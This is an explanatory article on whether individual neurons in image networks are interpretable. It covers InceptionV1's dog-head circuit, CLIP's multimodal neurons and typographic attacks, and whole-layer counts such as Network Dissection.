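$$h_{\text{jumble}} = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_d \big[\text{eye}(p+d) + \text{fur}(p+d) + \text{snout}(p+d)\big]\Big)$$

This detector's response doesn't depend on which way the dog faces, because it doesn't depend on where anything is. It needs no mirrored pairs, inhibition or merging step, but it would also fire for a scrambled face.

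Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced the more elaborate solution. They took it as a sign of real organisation, and the details of the weights support that interpretation. Some neurons detect a head together with a neck, and the head excites them only when it is on the correct side. At the merging step, left-facing and right-facing heads excite the final neuron in regions that extend in different directions from the centre. This lets the snouts meet at the same point, which would be unnecessary for detecting a jumble of parts.

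Olah and colleagues note in a footnote that parts of heads also influence the later detectors by more direct routes, which bypass the left and right pathways. The final neurons may therefore combine the elaborate solution with something closer to the jumble. Olah and colleagues gave no figure for how much each contributes, though this matters a great deal.

Experiments on other networks make the mirrored structure more believable but the merging less remarkable. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of several networks on 3D objects rendered from nine angles. In AlexNet, the first fully connected layer, which takes input from the whole image, responded differently to different views of an animal but similarly to mirror-image views. In an untrained AlexNet, this pattern did not increase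 comparably at that layer. Farzmahdi and colleagues attribute the effect to training on objects with matching left and right halves.

They then replaced that layer's learned weights with a plain average over all positions and got a very similar result. A network can thus learn to respond the same way to left and right without a specially learned merging step. A neuron's response to dogs facing either way is therefore not evidence that separate left and right pathways feed it. That evidence has to come from the weights, or from experiments that change them.

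### How the evidence compares

| Test | High-low frequency detectors | Dog-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | Yes, including the diversity term | Yes |
| Photographs | Strongest examples | Dataset examples |
| Drawn or rendered images | Two textures, varied in angle and frequency | A suggestion to use a 3D model |
| Incoming weights | Two groups of inputs, each tested separately | A summary with selected examples |
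| Outgoing weights | Boundary detectors and other neurons in mixed3b | Only within the circuit |
| Handwritten replacement | None reported | None reported |
| Edited weights | None reported | Promised for a later article |

Olah and colleagues wrote that all seven arguments for curve detectors could apply to high-low frequency detectors with some adjustment, and Schubert and colleagues made most of those arguments. For the final dog-head detector, Olah and colleagues considered optimized images and dataset examples together "already quite a strong argument". They planned to return to the circuit in depth and test their theory by editing its weights.

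That test seems never to have appeared. Distill, the online journal that published the Circuits articles, lists nine of them, and none is devoted to dog heads. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, briefly revisits the circuit. It shows the weights from the left-facing and right-facing detectors to the merged one and points out that the pattern flips. The paper examines this one step more closely but does not intervene on the circuit.

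The closest thing to a later check is a short preprint, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025). Bozoukov looked for features carried by combinations of neurons, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions. In mixed4b he found directions for animals facing left and for animals facing right, and both appeared to feed a single direction in mixed4c. He traced the link by deleting activity associated with the mixed4b directions and seeing what changed most in mixed4c.

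This is encouraging because Bozoukov used a different method and found left and right cases joining at about the same depth. But he didn't test the original neurons and gives no figure for the strength of the link. He also describes the mixed4c direction in two ways, as detecting animal faces and as detecting animals near the bottom of the image. Those descriptions imply different responses to new photographs.

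### Explanations fitted afterwards

Someone who has seen a neuron's images and weights can usually think of an explanation that fits both. If the dog-head weights had been a jumble, the team could have described the neuron as a detector of dog parts in any arrangement, which is also an understandable description. When either result would have counted as a success, the result is weak evidence that the network is legible, even if the description is right.

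An optimized image can also suggest the wrong explanation. The image for the AlexNet neuron that Hamblin and colleagues reduced to 13 kernels suggests something complicated, but the reduced circuit appears mainly to detect a magenta dot to the right of centre. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that an engineer can create such a mismatch deliberately. It presents a unit whose optimized image shows a donut, although the unit responds only to feathers in natural images.

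In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance*, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that qualitative researchers should always worry that "we may be fooling ourselves", and offered a prediction as reassurance. They trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 and forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. It developed counterparts to several of InceptionV1's neuron families, including curve, boundary and fur detectors. They called this a successful prediction, although earlier in the article they had treated it as an open question whether such a network would learn the same features or "something entirely different". The result supports the idea that these families are real, but it can't confirm the explanation of any particular circuit. The team also judged the network's accuracy to be abysmal.

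A better safeguard is to state in advance what an experiment should show and what result would count against the explanation. Hamblin and colleagues did this on a small scale with an AlexNet neuron that seemed to detect concentric circles. They reasoned that some of its connections might suppress its response to corners, an idea that would have failed if the neuron had fired for corners. They drew corners of many sizes and angles, and these inhibited the neuron.

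Olah and colleagues themselves wrote that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. For dog heads, the obvious experiment is to cut the left-facing pathway and measure the fraction of the final neuron's response that disappears:

$$D_{\text{left}} = 1 - \frac{\bar a_{\text{cut}}(\text{left-facing heads})}{\bar a_{\text{intact}}(\text{left-facing heads})}$$

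Here $\bar a$ is the average activation over photographs not used to write the explanation, and $D_{\text{right}}$ is the equivalent of $D_{\text{left}}$ for right-facing heads. If the published account is correct, $D_{\text{left}}$ should be large and $D_{\text{right}}$ small, and cutting the other pathway should reverse this. Removing the inhibition between the pathways should also make the final neuron respond more strongly to images with evidence for both directions.

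Hamblin and colleagues have already run a similar experiment on a polysemantic AlexNet neuron that responds to terriers and to metal cylinders. They searched for the connections that preserved its response to terriers, then did the same for cylinders. Each reduced circuit lost the response to the other category sooner than the response to its own. When they split the same images into two random halves instead, the resulting circuits were nearly identical, so the method itself didn't cause the separation. The same procedure could be applied to left-facing and right-facing dog heads.

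Any cut also needs to be compared with a random one, because removing neurons at random does some damage too. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports such a comparison for vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Removing the circuits it identified lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while removing the same number of random nodes lowered it by 0.81. If cutting the left-facing dog pathway did no more harm than a random cut, the mirrored neurons would still exist, but the network would mostly be using the direct routes described in the footnote.

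## Multimodal neurons in CLIP

Curve detectors and dog-head detectors respond to how something looks. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (March 2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI reported neurons that respond to a subject in almost any form, including photographs, drawings and its written name. They called these neurons multimodal and likened them to human brain cells that respond to both the face and the name of one celebrity.

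The label "Spider-Man neuron" is easy to understand but harder to test than "curve detector", because a program can draw curves at every angle, but nobody can generate every image related to Spider-Man.

### A network trained on captions

The neurons come from CLIP, an image-recognition system that OpenAI had announced two months earlier. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and both lists have the same length. OpenAI trained the two networks together on captioned images from the internet, so that an image and its own caption would have similar embeddings. If $u$ is the image's embedding and $c$ is the caption's, their similarity is

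$$s = \frac{u \cdot c}{\|u\|\,\|c\|}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between them. To classify a photograph, a user puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the sentence whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's.

Writing captions requires knowledge that assigning ImageNet's labels doesn't. Goh and colleagues point out that it is hard to caption a photograph of a politician without knowing who it is. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to photographs of people's faces but barely responds to drawings of faces or to text.

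The team mainly studied RN50-x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP. Its image side is a convolutional network, so a neuron is still a channel. The neurons in the article come from the last convolutional layer, which has 2,560 channels on a 9 × 9 grid. After this layer, an attention step combines the positions into a single embedding. The team found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model it examined, but had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest ones and didn't know why. The evidence therefore comes mainly from a network on which the method worked.

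### Which neurons the team showed

The article's main figure shows neurons that the team selected from four CLIP models and sorted by hand into families, such as holidays, brands and art styles. The team illustrated each neuron with whichever visualization showed it best. Because hand-picked examples can't show how common such neurons are, the team also checked a sample of 50 neurons from the layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable and 18% to be polysemantic with interpretable parts, and could not yet interpret the other 6%. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 76% runs from 64% to 88%.

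These judgements relied on feature visualizations, the photographs that most activated each neuron, and the English words that most activated it when drawn as images. All three show only what activates a neuron most strongly. The 76% is therefore the share of neurons with a clear theme in what activates them most, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had found such themes even in random directions in BERT. Goh and colleagues thought CLIP's neurons were easier to interpret than random directions, but this was only a qualitative impression. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) reported Goh saying that most of CLIP's neurons show evidence of being multimodal. The sample doesn't show whether that is true, because the team sorted the neurons by whether they were interpretable.

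CLIP also recognises many things that have no neuron of their own. The vast majority of the people it recognises correspond to combinations of neurons. According to OpenAI's research summary, *multimodal neurons*, CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. The team looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one, and the city didn't seem to break down into simpler units such as "California" and "city".

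Some of the polysemantic neurons had oddly related meanings. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues suspected that the meanings overlap in one respect, such as spelling, and that the neuron then generalises from each separately, but they had not ruled out coincidence.

### Separating the forms that drive one neuron

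Ordinary feature visualization works poorly on a neuron that responds to photographs, drawings and words. The optimizer often mixes these forms into an incoherent image or shows only one of them. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" introduced faceted feature visualization, which steers the optimizer towards a chosen theme, or facet, such as faces or text.

The researchers first collect images that fit the theme. They then train a simple classifier to tell these images from ordinary ones, using the activations of an earlier layer. The classifier's weights $w$ are high for earlier neurons that are typical of the theme. The appendix of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives the objective for the search:

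$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the earlier layer's activations and $f$ is the remaining computation, so $f(g(x))$ is the activation of the neuron under study. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The product estimates how much each earlier neuron contributes to the result, so the second term rewards images that excite the neuron through the theme. A simpler term, $w^{\top}g(x)$, would also reward faces or text that made no difference to the neuron, and the team got much worse pictures when they tried it.

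Since the researchers ask for a face, getting one is not evidence that the neuron normally responds to faces. The details that the search adds without being asked are more informative. With the face theme, it produced smiling, crying and wide-eyed faces for different emotion neurons, although the theme didn't specify an expression.

A visualization can also contain something the researchers didn't know to look for. An early visualization of a South Africa neuron contained the word "Imbewu", which the team then learned was the title of a South African television drama.

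### Spider-Man and Donald Trump

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man neuron, number 244, while looking through dataset examples. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from the films and comics. This is strong evidence that the neuron is multimodal. There is much less evidence about its weaker activations, because the team did its detailed labelling on other neurons.

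One neuron in CLIP responds to Donald Trump. Researchers collected about 650 images from across its range of activation, and a labeller sorted them by hand without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. Of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. They included caricatures, effigies and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats.

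The labels show how many strongly activating images relate to Trump, but not how many images of Trump activate the neuron. In a second test, which partly fills this gap, the team searched for photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone and compared the neuron's typical response to each person. It responded most strongly to Trump and more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues were struck by how well the responses matched an informal sense of who is associated with whom.

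The team also noticed that images related to black and gay rights strongly inhibited the neuron. The sample had only four such images, so the team searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each without looking at their activations. These images also inhibited the neuron, with totals roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. The pattern therefore held on a small set of new images, but this doesn't show that CLIP uses the negative totals, because the ReLU sets them to zero.

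"Trump neuron" is therefore a good label for the strongest activations, but the weaker ones cover a wider range of people and symbols. Goh and colleagues thought of such neurons as visual versions of a topic, and worried that calling them "concept neurons" would encourage people to overinterpret them.

### Emotions built from several neurons

CLIP has dozens of emotion neurons. The one for happiness responds to smiles and to words like "joy", and the one for surprise responds to "OMG!" and to faces that are mostly hidden. English has far more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, so "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines how CLIP represents the other emotions.

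They approximated the match between an image and a text as

$$\text{logit} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\;\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the image neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text embedding and $W$ is a fixed table of weights. For a given sentence, $Wx_{\text{text}}$ gives the weight of each image neuron. The team computed these weights for sentences such as "I am feeling jealous", then searched for a few neurons that best distinguished each emotion from the others. Jealousy came out as success plus grumpiness, boredom as relaxation plus grumpiness, and surprise as celebration plus shock. Some combinations were less innocent. "Confident" drew on a neuron for being overweight, and "pressured" on one for Asian culture.

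These sums are tidier than the raw results because the team removed some neurons by hand. To check the approximation, they fed CLIP a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This is evidence that the weights have the right sign, but it can't confirm the neurons' labels, since raising a badly labelled neuron would have had the same effect.

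### A region neuron that changes meaning

Other neurons respond to a particular region of the world, including its place names, architecture, clothing and wildlife. When Goh and colleagues showed CLIP an unlabelled world map, many of these neurons responded to the right part of it. The team estimated that about 4% of neurons are regional, or up to 8% on a looser definition. Some of the associations are prejudiced, such as a "Middle East" neuron that OpenAI reported was associated with terrorism.

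The team examined one African neuron by labelling more than 400 images without seeing how strongly each one activated it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from images of people of African descent. Someone who looked only at the top images would have concluded that the neuron detects national symbols and missed what usually makes it fire.

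The article's name for it, the East Africa neuron, is also doubtful, because the country name that activates it most strongly is Ghana, which is in West Africa. Goh and colleagues said they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate how CLIP's three African neurons differ, so a unit's legibility can depend on what the reader knows.

### Typographic attacks

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on a different object might cause the network to misclassify it. The team tested this by putting handwritten labels on household objects, and the labels often changed the classification. They called this a typographic attack.

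"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" measures how often added text makes a classifier built on CLIP's image neurons choose the intended wrong class. The test added text at eight fixed positions to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing only 7% to 8% of the pixels.

| Intended wrong class | Added text | Success rate | How the team found the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 95.4% | By studying neurons |
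| Great white shark | "shark" | 62.2% | By trying class names |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 46.5% | By studying neurons |
| Piggy bank | Three dollar signs | 36.4% | By studying neurons |

The attacks found by studying neurons are the ones relevant to legibility, because they test whether a person can use a description of a neuron to predict a mistake by the whole network. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so the team predicted that dollar signs in an image would make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. This happened in more than a third of cases.

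The general weakness would have been easier to guess, since Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read. Trying class names one after another also produced effective attacks. To show that the piggy-bank attack depends on this particular neuron, researchers would need to switch it off and see whether the attack still works.

The attacks also show that the neuron's category differs from the human one. A person who sees a dog with dollar signs written over it knows that the signs are not a piggy bank. The neuron activates strongly for both the signs and a piggy bank, so later layers cannot distinguish them from that activation alone. "Responds to piggy banks" accurately describes many of its activations, but anyone who took a high activation to mean that a piggy bank was present would be wrong when text had caused it.

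### The attention heads that carry text

Early defences tried to correct this weakness without locating its source. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes three: a learned transformation of CLIP's output, further training on images with misleading text, and an extra learned token before each class name.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the parts responsible in versions of CLIP that process images with a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and uses components called attention heads to move information between them. An additional position, the class token, collects the information that becomes the image's embedding.

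Hufe and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on the class token at each layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the added word. Accuracy for the object improved gradually with depth, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the end.

They then ranked the heads by how much of their attention fell on text, and switched off the highest-ranked heads one at a time, keeping each change that made the network more robust. Switching off at most 10.1% of the heads improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on images with misleading text, and lowered it by less than one point on ordinary images from the same classes. The attacks also became weaker when they reduced the attention these heads gave to the image patches, and stronger when they increased it.

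In these networks, text reaches the output largely through a small group of heads, and people can remove its influence while leaving most object recognition intact. A word and a picture may have similar effects but take partly separate routes. This is good evidence that some of CLIP's structure is legible, although the legible part here is a group of heads and not a neuron. The problem remains open, since *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) again looks for a "typographic reading circuit" and treats its existence as a working assumption.

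### What a neuron does to the output

Most of the labels in the 2021 article describe what activates a neuron, and the neuron's effect on the output could be broader or narrower than its label. One early result suggested that single neurons have a lot of influence. Goh and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that used an average of only three CLIP neurons per class, and its top five guesses included the right answer 56.4% of the time. Although that accuracy is poor for an ImageNet classifier, it is impressive for one that uses so few neurons.

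Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured the effects more directly in a vision transformer. Neurons in this kind of network have almost no direct influence on the output. Switching them off is also uninformative, because many neurons carry the same information and the others compensate. The study therefore measured what each neuron adds to the output through the attention heads in later layers. In simplified notation, this is

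$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i(I)\,a_i^h(I)\; v_{n,h}$$

where $I$ is the image, $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at patch $i$, $a_i^h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to that patch, and $v_{n,h}$ is a direction in embedding space that doesn't depend on the image.

For each neuron, this effect was significant in fewer than 2% of images. Replacing the effect with a multiple of one fixed direction barely changed CLIP's accuracy. Such rare, one-directional effects would make neurons easier to interpret if each direction stood for one concept, but a direction can stand for several. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated each direction as a sum of text embeddings, and for one neuron the leading words included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet". The images on which this neuron had the largest effect showed both boats and cars.

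The study needed 128 descriptions per neuron to approach CLIP's original accuracy. A long enough list of words can approximate almost any direction, so this doesn't mean that each neuron has 128 meanings. A better test is whether the words predict CLIP's mistakes. The study looked for neurons that connect unrelated concepts to a wrong class, had a language model write scenes containing those concepts, and generated the images. An average of 22.7 out of 100 images made CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. In the other four tasks, between 5 and 8 images succeeded. The descriptions contain information about CLIP's mistakes, but most of the predicted mistakes didn't happen.

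*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) examined the last convolutional layer, as Goh and colleagues had, in a larger network of the same type. One direction per neuron did not quite preserve ImageNet accuracy, which fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. Even four directions per neuron gave only 70.0%. A neuron's effect on the output depends partly on which attention head its signal passes through.

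Bu and Gandelsman therefore proposed the pair of a neuron and an attention head as a better unit. One neuron responds to butterflies in general, while its pairing with head 21 is most active for clothing with butterflies on it. Using one direction per pair preserves the full 70.7%, but it must, because a pair's contribution is always a multiple of one fixed vector. The pairs are still polysemantic, and because each neuron belongs to dozens of them, there are far more pairs than neurons to interpret.

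*Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis by Bocini (2025), also tested ten neurons in the layer that Goh and colleagues had studied, including the Trump neuron. Bocini chose neurons that looked highly selective and confirmed that all ten separated images of their concept from other images almost perfectly. He then set each neuron's activation to zero or doubled it, and measured how far the embedding moved. The effect ranged from 0.08 for a mushroom neuron to 0.31 for a fashion-model neuron. The Trump neuron scored 0.28, a large effect for one neuron out of 2,560. However, the score measures only how far the embedding moves, not whether the change has anything to do with Trump.

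Bocini also added noise, shuffled parts of the images or made small adversarial changes, and kept only the altered images that people still recognised. On a scale where 1 means no change in a neuron's average activation, the Trump neuron scored 0.24 and a puppy neuron 0.04. Ten hand-picked neurons can't represent the layer, and some of the changes were designed to disrupt the network. Even so, someone relying on the label "puppies" would have predicted the puppy neuron's response well on clean photographs but badly on altered ones that still plainly showed puppies.

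## Counting legible neurons across whole layers

Curve detectors, dog-head detectors and the Spider-Man neuron are selected cases. To learn how common legible neurons are, researchers have also gone through whole layers and recorded the neurons they could not interpret as well as those they could.

### The charge of cherry-picking

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too heavily on intuitions built from individual examples, and that this risked "illusory progress". Their two case studies were research on single neurons and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a network's decision. They wanted researchers to use intuitions only as a starting point for hypotheses that experiments could disprove.

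Räuker, Ho and colleagues criticized the use of selected examples more directly in *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, repeated the criticism in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of posts. An engineer looking for a fault needs to know how a method performs on average or at its worst, so its best cases are of little use.

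Olah and colleagues had already replied to a related worry, that such work is too qualitative to count as science. They pointed out that the discovery of cells was qualitative too. By their account, microscopes languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one, including the first picture of a cell.

This is a fair defence of qualitative evidence, but it doesn't address how the examples were selected. One good drawing shows that cells exist, but it took many more observations to show that all living things consist of them. Showing that the typical neuron is understandable also takes many observations.

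Olah and colleagues also held that claims about circuits are falsifiable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) partly supports this, describing the hypotheses in mechanistic and causal research as weakly to moderately falsifiable. But even rigorous tests of hand-picked neurons leave the rest of the layer unexamined.

### Sorting 1,056 neurons by hand

In 2020 the OpenAI team published an inventory of all 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers, sorted into groups with similar features. It grew out of Olah's effort to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. The team worked from feature visualizations, dataset examples, and the weights into and out of each neuron.

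The first layer is the simplest. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter post about the inventory, 85% of the layer's filters belong to two groups, one for lines and one for contrasting colours. Deeper layers have more groups, and the groups are less tidy.

| Layer | Neurons | Some of the groups | Where the labels are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast | About 15% fall outside the two main groups |
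| conv2d1 | 64 | Complex Gabors, colour contrast, low-frequency patterns | Neuron 44 fitted no category |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures | Shape neurons also respond moderately to incomplete shapes |
| mixed3a | 256 | Early curves, high-low frequency, small circles, black and white | Later layers often use "triangle" neurons just to detect several edges |
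| mixed3b | 480 | Boundaries, curves, fur, early heads | Many half-formed detectors of animal parts also respond to much else |

Complex Gabor neurons respond to an edge at a given angle, regardless of its exact position or which side is darker. Neuron 44 seems to have been hard to classify because it mixes several features. Gorton (2024) later split the neuron into simpler features in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

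Assigning a neuron to a group doesn't show that the neuron is legible, because someone who knows only that it belongs to the texture group can't predict which textures will excite it. The team suspected that some families were real, but described others as categories of convenience or low-confidence guesses. It had written whole articles about some neurons and spent only a few minutes on many others. The two families it tested most closely, ten curve detectors and fifteen high-low frequency detectors, make up 2.4% of the inventory.

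The people who sorted the neurons were also arguing that neurons are understandable. They did not report having anyone else repeat the sorting independently, so it is hard to say how often two people would agree. They released the categories as data files and let readers click on any neuron to see its strongest connections, partly so that readers worried about cherry-picking could check for themselves.

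*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to an outside check. A tuning dimension is a property of the input, such as orientation, that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons' activity. The paper's automatic method reportedly identified the correct dimensions for the first two layers of InceptionV1. This is evidence that those layers are organised around simple visual properties, though it doesn't test the labels of individual neurons.

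The team started with these layers because they were the easy ones. They lie close to the pixels, their circuits are only a few layers deep, and they hold about a tenth of the network's neurons. *Feature Visualization* notes in its appendix that some neurons from mixed4d onward respond to several unrelated things. A high success rate in the first five layers therefore doesn't show that the other nine-tenths of the neurons are as legible.

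The team compared its work to Mendeleev's arrangement of the elements, which came before any theory of why the elements fall into groups. The team left open whether its own groups reflect real clusters or are merely convenient for people.

### Matching neurons to a dictionary

An automatic count avoids some of these problems because the same rule applies to every neuron. The best-known one is *Network Dissection* (2017), by Bau, Zhou and colleagues. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had marked the regions showing any of 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects, parts of objects and scenes. The method then goes through four steps for each neuron:

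1. Find the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
2. Enlarge the neuron's activation grid to the size of the image, and mark the region $M_k(x)$ where neuron $k$ exceeds that level in image $x$.
3. Compare this region with $L_c(x)$, the region that people labelled with concept $c$.
4. Give the neuron the concept with the best overlap, provided the overlap is above a threshold.

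The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) equals 1 if the neuron's region and the concept's region always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its IoU was above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If the two regions have the same total area, they need to overlap on only about 8% of that area.

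MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Bau and colleagues worked, published counts for individual layers. In one network's third convolutional layer, 110 of 384 neurons (29%) passed, and together they matched 40 concepts. In what appears to be a nearly untrained version of such a layer, 55 of 384 (14%) passed. If that layer is nearly untrained, many neurons pass because of chance structure alone. But those 55 neurons matched only ten concepts, and a large share matched one texture, "chequered". The number of different concepts is therefore more informative than the number of neurons that pass, and Bau and colleagues used it as their main summary.

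By that measure, ResNet did best of the networks compared, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than those trained on ImageNet. The ranking partly reflects size, since ResNet's last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels while AlexNet's has 256, and a layer with more neurons has more chances to match something new.

Network Dissection also had people check its labels. Raters saw the patches that most activated each neuron in an AlexNet trained on scenes, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they agreed with a description written by a person for 194 of the 256 neurons, and accepted the method's label for 71% of those 194. In the first layer, they accepted the method's label for only 37% of the neurons that had an agreed description. Raters saw only the strongest activations,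 so a neuron could pass this test and still respond to something else most of the time.

The first layer scores low because the dictionary has entries for "red" and "sky" but none for an edge at 45 degrees. MIT CSAIL lists matches for 13 of 96 first-layer neurons in one network, several of them to the texture "veined". The OpenAI team, using its own vocabulary, could place 85% of InceptionV1's first layer in two groups. The networks differ, but no plausible difference between them would explain a gap that large.

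A missing word can also lead to a wrong label. The OpenAI team looked at Network Dissection's results for mixed3b and found many neurons that seemed to be ordinary curve, boundary or eye detectors but weakly matched whole objects. Neuron 372 best matched "cat", but the team thought it detected whiskers pointing left.

The two counts err in different ways. People sorting by hand can invent a category for whatever they find, so they rarely fail to categorize a neuron. A count based on a fixed dictionary misses features that have no entry, but its low threshold also includes neurons only loosely related to their labels.

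### Are neurons better than random directions?

Before Network Dissection, evidence suggested that single neurons had no special status. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activated individual neurons with those that most activated random directions. They found clear themes in both sets and concluded that individual neurons were no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

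Bau and colleagues tested this with a rotation. Suppose $f(x)$ is the list of 256 activations at one position in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Multiplying it by a random rotation matrix $Q$ gives a new list,

$$r = Q f(x)$$

in which each entry is a weighted combination of all 256 neurons. The rotation destroys no information. If $g$ is the rest of the network, then

$$g(Q^{\top} r) = g(f(x))$$

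so a network that undoes the rotation makes exactly the same predictions. If legible directions were everywhere, the rotated entries would match about as many concepts as the neurons did. They matched 80% fewer. Partial rotations produced smaller losses, and the loss grew with the size of the rotation.

This is strong evidence that training partly aligns concepts with individual neurons. Accuracy alone can't explain this alignment, because the rotated layer supports the same accuracy. One likely reason is the ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately and so treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions.

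The size of the weights in a rotation also helps explain the fall. The squared weights in each row of $Q$ add up to 1, so with 256 neurons a typical weight has a magnitude of about 1/16. A random direction therefore combines all the neurons in the layer, each with a small weight, and its highest values can come from dogs in one image and windows in another. Its marked region then overlaps only slightly with each of many concepts.

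Szegedy and colleagues may still have been right about what they saw. They judged by eye whether a few top images had something in common, and Bolukbasi and colleagues later found that random directions in BERT easily pass that kind of test. Network Dissection requires activations to overlap, across the whole dataset, with the image regions labelled with a concept chosen in advance, so a random direction can fail even if its top few images share a recognisable theme.

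Some random directions pass the test. After one rotation of a first layer, MIT CSAIL lists 10 of 96 directions as detectors, covering six concepts, mostly colours and simple textures. The test compares neurons only with random directions, so it doesn't show whether carefully chosen directions would be more legible than either.

How people build and train a network also seems to affect how well concepts align with its neurons. When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalization, a now-common technique that rescales each neuron's activity during training, the number of matched concepts fell sharply. Batch normalization doesn't rule out legibility, though, since ResNet uses it and had the most detectors.

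Recent work on language models also supports describing networks in terms of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in these models' MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, give as sparse a description as the directions found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse description involves few units at a time, which makes a circuit shorter to write down but doesn't guarantee that a person can understand each unit.

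### How the measure changes the answer

A neuron can look highly selective on one measure and poor on another. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures on the same AlexNet neurons. One of them compares a neuron's average activation for its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average for all other images, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

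$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the neuron responds to only one class, but scores close to 1 can be very misleading. A neuron that fires, always at the same strength, for 60% of the images in one class and 2% of all other images has a selectivity of 0.94. With 1,000 classes of equal size, though, about 97% of the images that make it fire belong to the other classes, because those classes contain 999 times as many images.

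Gale and colleagues found that this measure gave misleadingly high estimates, as did the share of a neuron's top images that belong to one class. When they instead counted hits and false alarms, the most selective neurons missed many images of their class, fired for many images of other classes, or both. They got similar results for neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier researchers had called object detectors, and concluded that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

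These results are strong evidence against labels such as "bus detector", but they have little bearing on whether neurons detect anything a person can describe. A neuron that detected fur perfectly would be a terrible detector of any one dog breed, and curve detectors would fail the test completely.

IoU has blind spots of its own. Network Dissection forces every neuron to mark the same fraction $\tau$ of positions. If a concept covers a fraction $\rho$, the overlap can't exceed the smaller of the two, and the union can't be less than the larger, so

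$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(\tau,\rho)}{\max(\tau,\rho)}$$

With $\tau$ at 0.5%, no neuron can reach an IoU of 0.04 for a concept that covers less than 0.02% or more than 12.5% of the area, however well it detects the concept.

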